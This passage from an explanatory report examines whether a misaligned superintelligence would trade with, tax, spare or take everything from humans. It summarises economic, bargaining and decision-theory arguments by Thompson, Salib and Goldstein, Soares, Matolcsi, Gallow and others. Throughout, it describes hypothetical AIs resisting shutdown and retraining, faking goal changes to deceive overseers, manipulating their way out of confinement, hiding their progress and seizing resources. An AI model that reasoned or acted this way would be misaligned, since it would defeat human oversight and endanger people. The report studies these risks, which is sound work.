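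Barnett thinks technology may well improve fast enough to raise wages for many years, but can't do so forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AIs lowers wages. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below what people need to live, because workers would starve until labour became scarce again. AIs remove that limit if they can do the same work on less energy. Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

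Like Restrepo, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) expects labour's share of total income to approach zero, but it takes no firm position on wages. It says wages rise in the simplest models, because human bodies would work as well as ever and people would still have some comparative advantage, but that they could also fall to zero.

These views are closer than they look, because Restrepo's argument for higher wages applies only if land and energy are not the limiting factors, and Barnett's argument for starvation wages applies only if they are. Barnett seems more likely to be right about the very long run, since no technology can collect more sunlight than the Sun gives off.

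The wage question is nearly the same as the question about h and m. If the price of food reflects what machines could do with the same land and energy, someone whose wage doesn't cover their food is using resources that would produce more if machines used them. In Barnett's scenario, people could still live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. But a paperclip maximiser that could take everything would have no reason to honour their shares or give them anything.

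### When trade would beat taking

The case for trading with humans looks strongest when an AI is new. It would run on chips and electricity that people produce, so killing its suppliers would shut it down. Restrepo remarks that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working. He cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers managed about 10²¹ as of early 2023. By those estimates, all the computers together matched between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The total has grown since, and a program may not need to copy a whole brain to do a job, but a new AI would still find human workers very valuable. It would also gain little from their land until it had the machines to use it.

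A paperclip maximiser that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive, along with anyone whose death would make them stop working, but that reason doesn't cover anyone else.

The gains from trade would shrink as the agent built its own industry, and working with humans could become a nuisance. In the June 2026 interview, Patel suggested that factories designed for AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people would have trouble fitting humans in, even where humans had a comparative advantage. The economist Phil Trammell agreed, and added that one slow or unreliable human step could slow production or make the finished product worse. People might still be useful for some of Grace's niche tasks while robots were slow to build.

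A rough calculation suggests when even those uses would no longer make a person worth keeping. Crops store about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, so feeding a 100-watt human body takes around 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels with 20 per cent efficiency would turn the same light into 2,000 watts of electricity. The agent would therefore gain by keeping the person only if they did more for paperclip production than machinery running on 2,000 watts. A good mechanic could easily do that while robots are clumsy. But if a machine could do a person's work on 100 watts, the land that feeds one person could power twenty such machines.

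A paperclip maximiser would gain more from trading with humans than from taking their land only while people could do some useful job with fewer resources than a machine, or while it still lacked the equipment to exploit the land. If it planned ahead, it would use its profits from the trade to build machines to replace them.

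## Bargaining with an agent that could take everything

A paperclip maximiser that didn't want to trade could still benefit from keeping humans alive, by taking part of what they make each year without payment. The economist Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that this would often bring an AI more than taking everything at once. He assumes an AI that gives human welfare no weight and needs zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. He then works through four situations, starting with the one in which humans are strongest.

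### Sanctions and rivals

Suppose first that humans can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity and computing power. The AI would prefer to steal zinc, but would rather buy it than be punished for stealing it. It therefore buys the zinc if it expects humans to punish theft, which they will do only if the theft would hurt them more than enforcement would. If a theft would cost humans $10 million and punishing it would cost them $4 million, they would punish it, so the AI buys the zinc. If punishing it would cost $15 million, they would accept the loss, so the AI steals. Thompson expects humans to tolerate some theft by AIs, just as societies tolerate some crime.

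Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but has equally strong rivals. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. If the AI took everything, they would leave, so a patient AI takes only as much as they will put up with. This assumes that the AI can't stop people from leaving and that a rival would take less. It also assumes that the rival would let them in, which it would have no reason to do if its machines could make better use of its land than the newcomers could.

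Thompson also mentions an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that a paperclip maximiser might not seize everything, because it might have to delegate the work to other AIs that it couldn't control. Thompson sets this aside and assumes an AI strong enough to control any helpers.

### Taxing people who can't leave

In the third situation, a single AI rules everywhere and people cannot escape. Thompson borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in what his subjects produce. If he takes everything this year, they will have less reason to produce next year. A secure AI might likewise tax people but leave them enough to keep working.

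Let S be the AI's gain from taking everything now, T the yearly tax and s the yearly gain after the theft. Let δ be the AI's yearly discount factor, so that a gain n years away counts for δⁿ of its full value. Taxing forever is then worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ),

while taking everything is worth

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs / (1 − δ).

Taxing is at least as good if T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

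δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

With S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, for example, the threshold discount factor is 70/95, or about 0.74. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values the tax at 300 and the theft at 145, so it taxes. An AI with a discount factor of 0.5 values the tax at 60 and the theft at 105, so it takes everything.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it could back itself up and would have no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that making AIs short-sighted, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could backfire. He also thinks an AI might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule to encourage people to produce more.

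People would survive under such a ruler, but they would lose control of their future. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning fits a slave-owner, who would provide food, healthcare and education as long as these raised output. The argument also gives the AI no reason to keep people who will never produce more than they use.

### If machines could use the same land

Thompson assumes that S > T > s, so the AI gains less each year after the theft (s) than it would have from the tax (T). This makes sense if the people it robbed are still there and no longer bother to produce much. But the AI could remove them and put machines on their land.

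If the machines yield 40 a year, the threshold becomes (100 − 30) / (100 − 40) = 70/60, or about 1.17. A discount factor can't be greater than 1, so no amount of patience would make the AI prefer the tax. This variation, which is the report's own, changes one of Thompson's assumptions but keeps his algebra.

| Yearly gain after the theft (s) | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes |
|---|---|
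| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | None |

An AI's patience can protect people only if T is greater than s, that is, if they pay more in tax than machines could make with the same resources. Trade depends on much the same condition. If people can't pay that much, the AI's patience makes their position worse. With s = 40, an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 gains 80 more from theft than from taxation, and one with a discount factor of 0.99 gains 1,060 more.

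If the machines took a lot of resources to build, that would protect people only from an impatient AI. Suppose removing people and building the machines used 500 units at the start. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would value taking the land at 360 and taxing people at 600, so it would tax them. At 0.99, it would value the two options at 3,560 and 3,000, so it would take the land. Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser is perfectly patient, so it would accept almost any one-off loss for a higher yearly yield.

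Thompson's reply rests on comparative advantage. He argues in a footnote that even if the AI were better than humans at making zinc, its computing power might be more useful for designing nanomachines or solving interstellar engineering problems. It would then gain by leaving the zinc to humans and taxing them. Suppose that, in the example, running the machines used computing power that could bring in 15 a year elsewhere. The machines' net yield would then be 25, the threshold would fall to 70/75, or about 0.93, and a patient AI would tax humans after all.

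How well this reply works depends on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it gains by hiring people to look after its servers, because people don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, which people do need, it does better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

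Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and so run out of chips before energy. That could protect people for a while. But an AI with energy to spare would presumably build more chip factories until energy, land or materials became scarce again. A superintelligence could also probably run a zinc mine with little of its computing power. Thompson's reply therefore looks strongest for an AI that has only just taken over.

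### Payment in advance

Thompson's last situation is the worst for humans. The AI is all-powerful and has only one chance to take anything from them, perhaps because many AIs have a weak hold on the same territory. It has no future tax income to protect, so it will steal any large stock of zinc it finds.

People can respond to the threat of theft by producing only what they need to live. The AI can't steal zinc that hasn't been produced yet, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

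Suppose the AI would gain 20 from buying zinc, 15 from ignoring people and doing something else, and 5 from robbing them of what little they have. Delivery takes time, so the AI multiplies the 20 by a discount factor β. It pays in advance if 20β is at least 15, or β is at least 0.75. If it is less patient, it leaves people alone and they stay poor.

This too assumes that people own nothing else worth taking. If their land would bring the AI 40, it would take the land, however little zinc they had. Everyone would also have to hold out together, and the AI might force them to work.

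Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't flee, and the AI is impatient. The example with machines contradicts this, because even a perfectly patient AI takes everything there. He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that they could bribe it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

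### Compromise between agents of similar strength

Barnett thinks that human wages will probably fall below subsistence eventually, but he is more hopeful about peace with AIs that have different goals. He points out that a paperclip maximiser could take a job and spend its wages on paperclips, and that it would earn very high wages if it were exceptionally able. An attempt to seize power could fail, and every ally it recruited might reveal the plan. Humans could live off their capital when their wages no longer supported them.

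Barnett also expects AIs to want a stable legal system for their own protection. Each generation of AIs would expect newer ones to overtake it, so it would have reason to oppose any rule that let more capable agents rob less capable ones. This is the weakest part of his case, because AIs could protect one another's property and still take everything from humans, as MIRI expects. Human societies have likewise looked after their own elderly while seizing land from foreigners. Barnett doesn't think peace is certain, and he puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 per cent, if AI transforms the world this century.

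The rest of his case relies on a standard puzzle about war. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree on roughly the division that a war would produce, without fighting. Salib and Goldstein give the example of humans and AIs who each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side can expect half of the remaining 80 per cent, or 40 per cent of the original total. Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than that is better for both.

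More generally, let p be the AI's chance of winning a war and c the share of resources the war would destroy. The AI expects p(1 − c) from fighting, so it will leave humans at most 1 − p(1 − c). Humans expect (1 − p)(1 − c) from fighting, so they will reject any smaller share.

| AI's chance of winning | Share that war destroys | Least that humans would accept | Most that the AI would leave them |
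|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| 99% | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

Two agents of similar strength can both do well out of a compromise. As the AI grows stronger, humans can hope for less, but they might not need much. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so even a tiny risk of defeat could make the AI prefer to leave humans their sunlight, provided that each side could trust the other to keep the peace.

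### Why the two sides might fight anyway

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon explained why rational states sometimes fight even though war is wasteful. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises his two main explanations. States have private information about their strength and resolve, which they have reason to misrepresent. They also face commitment problems, meaning that a state can't make a believable promise if it will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it.

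Salib and Goldstein argue that today's law makes conflict between humans and capable AIs likely. The law treats an AI as its owner's property, and the owner will want to shut down or retrain one that pursues the wrong goals. The AI has reason to prevent this, and people have reason to stop it from trying. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown and retraining as attacks on the AI, and they illustrate the conflict with made-up payoffs.

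| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking brings 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

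A contract not to attack wouldn't solve the problem, because if the AI broke it and won, there would be no court left to enforce it and perhaps no humans left alive.

A legal right for AIs to stay switched on wouldn't reliably help either. Suppose humans respect this right but still make the AI work for them. The AI will rebel unless it gets more than 1,000, and humans would rather leave it alone unless they keep more than 3,000. With 5,000 to divide, humans could keep 3,500 and give the AI 1,500. But if a one-sided attack brought only 3,999 to divide, no division could satisfy both.

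Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals that courts can enforce, such as exchanging computing time for a vaccine. In their model, each side gains 3 from each deal, so after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

That total ignores discounting. An impatient AI might never find enough deals, though Salib and Goldstein think discounting would generally just raise the number needed. If δ is now the discount factor from one deal to the next, an endless series of deals is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, that is a yearly discount factor of about 0.8, which is not very demanding, but the AI would have to be almost perfectly patient if there were only one deal a year.

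Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other see less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging about conflict between groups of humans, but neither group in these cases could replace the other with machines, as a superintelligence could replace humans.

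### How a growing power gap makes this worse

Commitment problems are worst when one side is quickly becoming stronger. Suppose humans and an AI share 100 units of output a year for ten years, and a war would reduce this to 80 in every remaining year. If they fight in the first year, each side has an even chance of winning, so humans can expect 40 units a year, or 400 in total.

From the second year on, the AI would win 95 per cent of the time. It could expect 0.95 × 80 = 76 units a year from fighting, so it would never leave humans more than 24 a year. Even if it gave them all 100 units in the first year, they would get at most 100 + 9 × 24 = 316 over the ten years. Humans would therefore do better to attack while they still have a good chance of winning, even though an equal split for ten years would have given each side 500. The AI would be willing to promise an equal split, but humans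 know that it would have no reason to keep the promise after the first year. If the AI expected them to attack, it would have reason to hide its progress or strike first.

Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that commitment problems are especially likely between humans and AIs, partly because AI capabilities could jump suddenly. He also expects each side to misjudge the other, because people find it hard to measure what an AI can do or understand how it works.

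Salib and Goldstein think that trade can overcome the problem of shifting power because it makes both sides richer, but only while the AI expects to gain more from future trade than from an attack. They accept that a powerful enough AI would attack, but they think it would have to be extremely powerful, able to win with few losses and almost no risk before humans could destroy the things it wanted.

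To put off that day, they suggest forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight and setting up a system that would cripple advanced chip production if humans were about to lose. These measures might work on an AI of roughly human ability, but they would do little against one that could already take everything, unless it still depended on human chip factories.

Even an AI that needs humans might not treat them well. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models bargaining between humans and an AI that doesn't care about them. If the AI has enough bargaining power, humans end up below the model's baseline even when the AI depends on them completely. Conflict would hurt humans, so they are in a weak position to refuse a bad deal.

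### Changing goals to win trust

An AI could make its promises believable by changing its final goals so that it would still want to keep those promises once it was strong. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a paperclip maximiser that does this. It starts out less intelligent than a human and improves itself to roughly human level, which frightens its programmers. They hope it will make them rich and famous, so instead of switching it off, they ask what it can do to reassure them.

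The AI considers promising to look after its programmers. But it realises that it would break the promise as soon as it no longer feared the off switch, and that they probably know this. It therefore rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes. Later it gives a third of the weight to human flourishing, and makes its code easier to read so that people can check the change. By the time it is superintelligent, it no longer wants to turn anyone into paperclips.

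Agents normally have reason to keep their final goals. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent usually has reason to change them only if the change would lead to more of what it originally wanted, it cares how others will treat it, and others can see at least part of its goals.

As a made-up example, suppose that the AI would make a million clips if nobody stopped it, but that its programmers have a 90 per cent chance of switching it off unless it changes its goal. If it keeps its goal, it can expect to make 100,000 clips. If it changes its goal, it will spend only half its resources on clips, but the chance of a shutdown falls to 10 per cent, so it can expect to make 0.9 × 500,000 = 450,000 clips. The AI therefore has a good reason to give up its goal of maximising clips.

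The AI would do even better if it could fake the change. Success would bring it a million clips, so if getting caught meant being shut down, it would try this whenever its chance of success was above 45 per cent. In the story, the AI decides that its programmers would be too likely to catch it. Real programmers would need a way to inspect an AI's goals that the AI couldn't fool. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists tools for looking inside AI systems among the ways AIs might one day make their commitments verifiable.

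Even a genuine change might not last because, as Miller and colleagues point out, the AI could hide a program that later restored its old goal. The changed AI wouldn't want this, and in the story it spends a lot of computing power searching for such a program. But if humans suspect that one exists, they will trust the AI less, and it will have less to gain from changing.

Changing its goals could therefore make a weak paperclip maximiser safer for humans, if humans could check those goals and could still switch it off. Miller and colleagues don't expect an AI to change its goals if it quickly becomes the most powerful agent, because it would no longer need anyone's trust.

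## Keeping humans, or records of them, for information or later payment

A paperclip maximiser that no longer needed human workers or anyone's trust might still gain by keeping people, because it could study them or someone else might pay it for them. Neither benefit depends on what humans can produce, so better machines would not necessarily make people worthless to it.

### What the agent could learn from people

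Studying humans could help the agent work out what other superintelligences are like. It may meet rivals as it spreads through space, and it would benefit from knowing in advance what they want and how hard they would fight. Evolved creatures presumably built many of those rivals, and humans are the only such builders it can examine closely.

*Our Reality* (2025) argues that a paperclip maximiser would simulate huge numbers of evolved species to see what superintelligences they build, and that our universe is probably one of the simulations. The results would help the agent decide how many resources to put into weapons, and might let it avoid wars. The post also lists reasons for doubt. The agent might use fewer resources by estimating the answer without simulations, and intelligent life may be so rare that the agent never meets a rival.

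Chakrabarti (2025) uses a similar argument in an open letter to future AIs, an update of a 2023 letter by Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and a fourth author. Chakrabarti presents humanity as a real example of an advanced species that evolved, and so as evidence about others, and also points out that the agent will know far more later and may find uses for humans that it can't foresee now. Recreating them would probably take more effort than leaving them alone, and the recreated people would be less inclined to trust it.

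These are good reasons to keep the information, but the agent could do that without keeping the people. With a detailed enough scan of a brain, it could run that mind as a computer program as often as it liked, changing one condition at a time, which nobody can do with a living person.

Living people would be a better source of information than scans only while the agent doubted its scans, and even then it wouldn't need many of them. All eight billion share one evolutionary history, so the second billion would add little to what the agent had learned from the first. A rebuttal to the 2023 letter *An appeal to AI superintelligence* accepts that some of the letter's arguments justify keeping some humans, but far fewer than are alive now.

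Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, on their book's website, they argue that an AI interested in minds could build more interesting ones out of the same matter. An AI that cared about history might store human brains, or just a file recording where people's atoms used to be. An AI that valued humans for information would therefore have reason to keep scans of them, and perhaps a small captive population for a while.

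### Selling humans to aliens

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022), Soares suggests that a paperclip maximiser might save scans of human brains in case it met aliens willing to pay for them in paperclips. Friendly aliens might then revive the people and give them somewhere to live. Yudkowsky and Soares later called such a sale the most plausible way they know for humanity to go on living, though they warn that the buyers might want humans for their own purposes.

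The payment would not have to be large. Suppose that storing the scans uses material for a billion clips, and that the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting a buyer. It should store them if it expects such a buyer to pay more than 10¹⁵ clips. At a gram each, that many clips weigh about as much as an asteroid one kilometre across, which is a tiny amount for a civilisation with whole galaxies. The wait might be very long, though that wouldn't matter to a perfectly patient agent. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away.

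A sale would save living people only if buyers paid extra for humans whom the agent had never killed, rather than copies. Chakrabarti suggests that aliens might care about this difference, and that old radio signals from Earth might let them tell survivors from later copies. They might then distrust an AI that had wiped out its makers. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, also on the book's website, replies that superintelligences would deal with one another for benefits they could verify, regardless of how either had treated humans. It adds that the agent would also have to consider opposite possibilities, such as an alien upset that it had let humans live.

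Those two possibilities probably don't cancel out, because evolved aliens seem more likely to sympathise with an AI's makers than to want them dead. But sympathy may not be enough. A reader of Redwood Research's estimates saw only a 5 to 10 per cent chance that trade with aliens would give an AI any reason to keep humans. The aliens would have to want humans in particular, and so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere would not make up for losing them.

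### Trade without contact

Some people hope the payment could come from someone the agent never meets, through acausal trade. This is cooperation between parties who cannot communicate but can predict each other.

Suppose Ann and Ben live on separate islands and have no contact. Ann wants a lighthouse built on Ben's island, and Ben wants trees planted on Ann's. Each knows how the other thinks, and each will do what the other wants only if they predict that the other will do the same. If both expect cooperation, both get what they want without ever communicating. But if Ben would build the lighthouse whatever Ann did, she would have no reason to plant the trees.

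Whether an agent can trade like this depends on its decision theory, its rule for choosing between actions. An agent using causal decision theory considers only what its action causes, while one using logical decision theory, which Soares and Yudkowsky favour, also considers what others do because they predicted its choice.

The difference shows up in Newcomb's problem. A player can take two boxes or only the second. The first contains $1,000, and a predictor has put $1 million in the second only if it expected the player to leave the first behind. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because the money is already in place, while a logical decision theorist takes only the second. If the predictor is right with probability p, taking only the second box brings an average of p × $1,000,000, and taking both brings (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking one box is better on average whenever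 p is above 0.5005.

### Soares's case against relying on it

Soares wrote his essay because he kept hearing that an agent using logical decision theory would be friendly enough to leave humanity a few stars. In his opening parable, someone fills both boxes regardless of what the player will do. The logical decision theorist takes both, because leaving the $1,000 behind would gain it nothing. A paperclip maximiser would likewise cooperate only to get more paperclips. If people had built it by accident, their actions would not have depended on whether it repaid them, so by Soares's reasoning it would owe them nothing.

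He then supposes that people have locked the agent up and offer to release it in return for half the universe. If their best guess is that there is a 50 per cent chance it would pay, they may still let it out, because they expect to get a quarter of the universe on average. But they would release an AI that planned to cheat just as readily, and it would keep everything. The bargain works only if people can read the AI's mind well enough to avoid releasing a cheat. Soares thinks anyone who could do that could probably build an AI that wanted to help. He also thinks that a real superintelligence would simply manipulate its way out.

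Humans also could not repay the agent later out of the share it gave them. If it gave them half the universe and they gave back 1 per cent of the whole, it would end up with 51 per cent instead of everything.

The remaining buyers who might pay a paperclip maximiser to keep humans are outside our universe, or outside a simulation that contains it. Soares objects that they would have to pay in paperclips and choose humans over everything else they could buy, such as giant gold obelisks. Anyone who wanted flourishing civilisations could get them more cheaply in a universe that no paperclip maximiser controlled.

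### Matolcsi's offer

Matolcsi accepts many of these points but specifies who would reward the AI: a human civilisation that has built an AI with the goals it intended and then settled much of space. This civilisation would simulate many societies on the verge of building superintelligence, realistically enough to fool a new AI. If an AI took over in one of them, the simulators would watch what it did. Before testing whether its world was real, the AI would have to change its own code so that it never harmed humans and left them free on Earth for at least a billion years. In return, the simulators would give it ten real planets. Otherwise, it could expect at best a computer to run on.

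An AI in the real world couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it might spare humans just in case. Versions of this idea go back at least to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson. In Matolcsi's version, an agent using causal decision theory could accept the offer too, because its good behaviour would cause the reward if it was in a simulation.

Let q be the share of worlds like ours in which humans succeed and run the simulations or, if there is only one world, the AI's probability that they did. Let B be the total reward that one such civilisation pays, and let c be what an AI in the real world loses by sparing humans. If the worlds are equally large, sparing them brings more paperclips when

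qB > (1 − q)c.

Suppose humans succeed in one world in ten and run nine simulations, paying ten planets in each, so the total reward B is 90 planets. If sparing the Earth costs one planet, the expected gain is 0.1 × 90 = 9 planets and the expected loss is 0.9, so the AI spares humans. Ninety simulations that paid one planet each would give the same figures, so the number of simulations affects a paperclip maximiser's decision only by changing the total reward.

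However, the agent would lose more from delaying its expansion than from giving up the planet. Matolcsi accepts this and would raise the payment to cover the delay. He thinks enough people care about their friends and families that future humans would spend around one part in ten million of their resources on such rewards.

| Loss from sparing humans | Total reward | Share of worlds in which humans must succeed |
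|---|---|---|
| 1 planet | 90 planets | 1 in 91 |
| A month's delay (1 part in 60 billion) | 90 planets | Almost all |
| A month's delay (1 part in 60 billion) | 1 part in 10 million | 1 in 6,000 |
| A year's delay, with aliens also taking space (1 part in 100 million) | 1 part in 10 million | 1 in 11 |

The reward would also have to favour living people over scans. Matolcsi would give ten planets for leaving humanity alone on Earth, two for leaving a small free population, and at most two for running everyone as a computer program. Suppose future humans kept those proportions and offered one part in ten million for leaving humanity alone. If programs used a trillionth of the AI's resources, as Redwood guesses, and keeping people alive caused a month's delay, the AI would do so only if humans succeeded in more than about 1 world in 5,000. If they succeeded in fewer than that but more than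 1 in 20,000, it would kill them and run the programs.

### How many worlds could pay

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares argues that q could be far smaller than people's optimism suggests. Someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance may just be unsure whether nearly all worlds like ours succeed or nearly all fail. These worlds are branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a random physical event happens in some branch. If humans were 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, only about 1 branch in 4 × 10²² would survive. Even with everything they owned, the survivors could hardly buy a single star for humans in the other branches.

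Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt reply that if the outcome were so nearly fixed, Soares's own work on AI safety would be almost pointless. Greenblatt notes that a tiny random event decades ago could have decided whether Soares was born. If his life lowers the chance of an AI takeover by even one in ten billion, q can't be much smaller than that for worlds that split from ours before his birth.

This answers the most extreme figure well, but the offer would still require too much of the survivors. If humans succeeded only once in ten billion times, the survivors would have to give up about a sixth of everything they owned to make up for a month's delay. Matolcsi's argument therefore works only if human success is reasonably common, though it needn't be likely.

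Future humans might also decline to pay once they were safe. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his adult wealth on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his wealth that way. That seems plausible, especially since a small minority of people could cover the whole payment.

### Who else might be watching

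Some AI researchers have proposed a less resource-intensive approach, which is to train an AI in a series of ever larger simulations so that it is never sure it has reached the real world. *Message to Any Future AI* likewise tells its intended reader that it is probably being tested for benevolence in a simulation with an unknown number of levels. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to detect any simulation today's developers could build. For example, it could make a clever stock trade and check whether a billion human-level trades followed. Their argument is convincing for current developers, but Matolcsi's simulators would own galaxies and could use real planets if they had to.

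Yudkowsky and Soares also see no particular reason why simulators would favour AIs that treat humans well. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of humans are among the most likely to simulate Earth. The maximiser in *Our Reality* would have its own reasons to run the same simulations, but it wouldn't reward mercy. Simulations without a reward wouldn't undermine Matolcsi's offer to an agent that counts only real paperclips, because its choice makes no difference in them. Rewards for the opposite behaviour would undermine the offer, and Soares suggests that simulators might equally reward an AI for pursuing its own goal as effectively as possible.

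After a private discussion with Matolcsi, Soares withdrew his claim that the payers could not work out which AIs to simulate. He also granted that the share of aliens who would pay under such a bargain is not negligible. But he still thinks the bargain amounts to selling humans to aliens, because a civilisation willing to give an AI two stars for leaving humans one star could instead buy the humans for one star and give them the other. The AI would then only need to have kept copies of the humans.

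Even if the AI accepted Matolcsi's terms, many people could die before it took control. Matolcsi would reduce its reward for each death, but he admits that an AI still seeking power would accept the reduction if killing people improved its chance of taking control of the universe.

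## Whether useful resources are resources an agent would seize

Hardly anyone expects a real AI to want only paperclips. The worry about real systems relies on Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which implies that agents with very different goals would want resources too. Several philosophers accept that resources are useful for most goals but deny that this means most agents would seize them.

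### Three claims about resources and power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together.

| Thorstad's name for the claim | What it says | What a defender has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Realisation | Resources and power would help with many goals | Agents that had them would be more likely to succeed |
| Goal Pursuit | Many intelligent agents would pursue them | They are worth the time, the risk and whatever else the agent gives up |
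| Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Many agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently | More is still better at that point, and nothing else the agent wants outweighs the harm |

An agent can find a resource such as money useful without being willing to seize it. Almost anyone could achieve more of their goals with more money, and most people work to get it. But Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people try to rule the world, and he thinks most would find the prospect unappealing.

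Bostrom infers the second claim from the first, but arguments for AI catastrophe need the third. Goal Pursuit alone wouldn't make an agent dangerous, since an AI that worked for a monthly salary would also be pursuing resources.

### Resources that are not worth the trouble

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses himself as an example to show why the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one. Trying would take time that he values more than the money, and he might well fail.

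He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. If it stopped to invent new technology, hoard resources or take you apart for your atoms, the milk would arrive later. If the trip takes 20 minutes and a faster vehicle would cut it to 5, the AI should build the vehicle only if that takes less than 15 minutes.

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make the first claim trivially true. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, then every agent is better off with it. An agent would also be no worse off for being able to dance the Macarena if that ability had no drawbacks, but it doesn't follow that AIs will spend their time dancing. Other writers, including Alexander Turner and colleagues in their theorems about power-seeking, define power as having more options. Gallow thinks more options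 can be a disadvantage, because an agent has to spend time choosing between them and others may resent it for having them.

### What random desires would favour

If intelligence can go with almost any goal, someone who knew nothing about a superintelligence's desires might treat them as random. Gallow does this for an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, giving every possible future a random number for how much Sia wants it. Each number is drawn independently from a distribution with the same average, and is as likely to fall above that average as below it by any given amount. Sia then chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

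Gallow proves that, given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. The difference between their expected utilities is a sum of random terms, each as likely to favour one act as the other, so the sum is equally likely to favour either. This is true even if one act is to seize a continent and the other is to sit still.

With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to come out best. If the random numbers follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to

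√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …),

where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. An act with one certain outcome has a spread of 1. A coin flip has a spread of about 0.71, and an act with four equally likely outcomes has a spread of 0.5, because very good and very bad outcomes partly cancel out. The certain act is therefore more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. Sia would choose it about 38 per cent of the time, the coin flip 33 per cent and the four-way gamble 29 per cent, which are also the figures in Gallow's own illustration. So his first finding is a mild bias towards leaving less to chance.

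The second bias he describes is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between prizes a and b, and that changing her desires would make her choose a. If she keeps her desires, she can have whichever prize she now likes better, so she gets the better of two random values instead of just one. If all three values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

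The third bias, towards having more choices later, works the same way. If Sia sees one prize a day for ten days and can take only one, the first prize is her favourite one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten. She may prefer a risky option that leads to many further choices over a safe one that leads to none, so this isn't a bias towards staying alive.

Gallow finds no such bias towards resources, technology or self-improvement in themselves. The results of new technology are hard to predict, so the first bias may count against it. Killing all humans might leave Sia with fewer choices, since agents tend to force decisions on each other. He also stresses that "more likely" need not mean "likely". Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

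He does prove that each of n acts has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the one Sia chooses. With four acts, that is 12.5 per cent, which would be alarming if one of them were exterminating humanity. But a real agent has far more than four options, so the guaranteed minimum is close to zero.

### Whole plans and first steps

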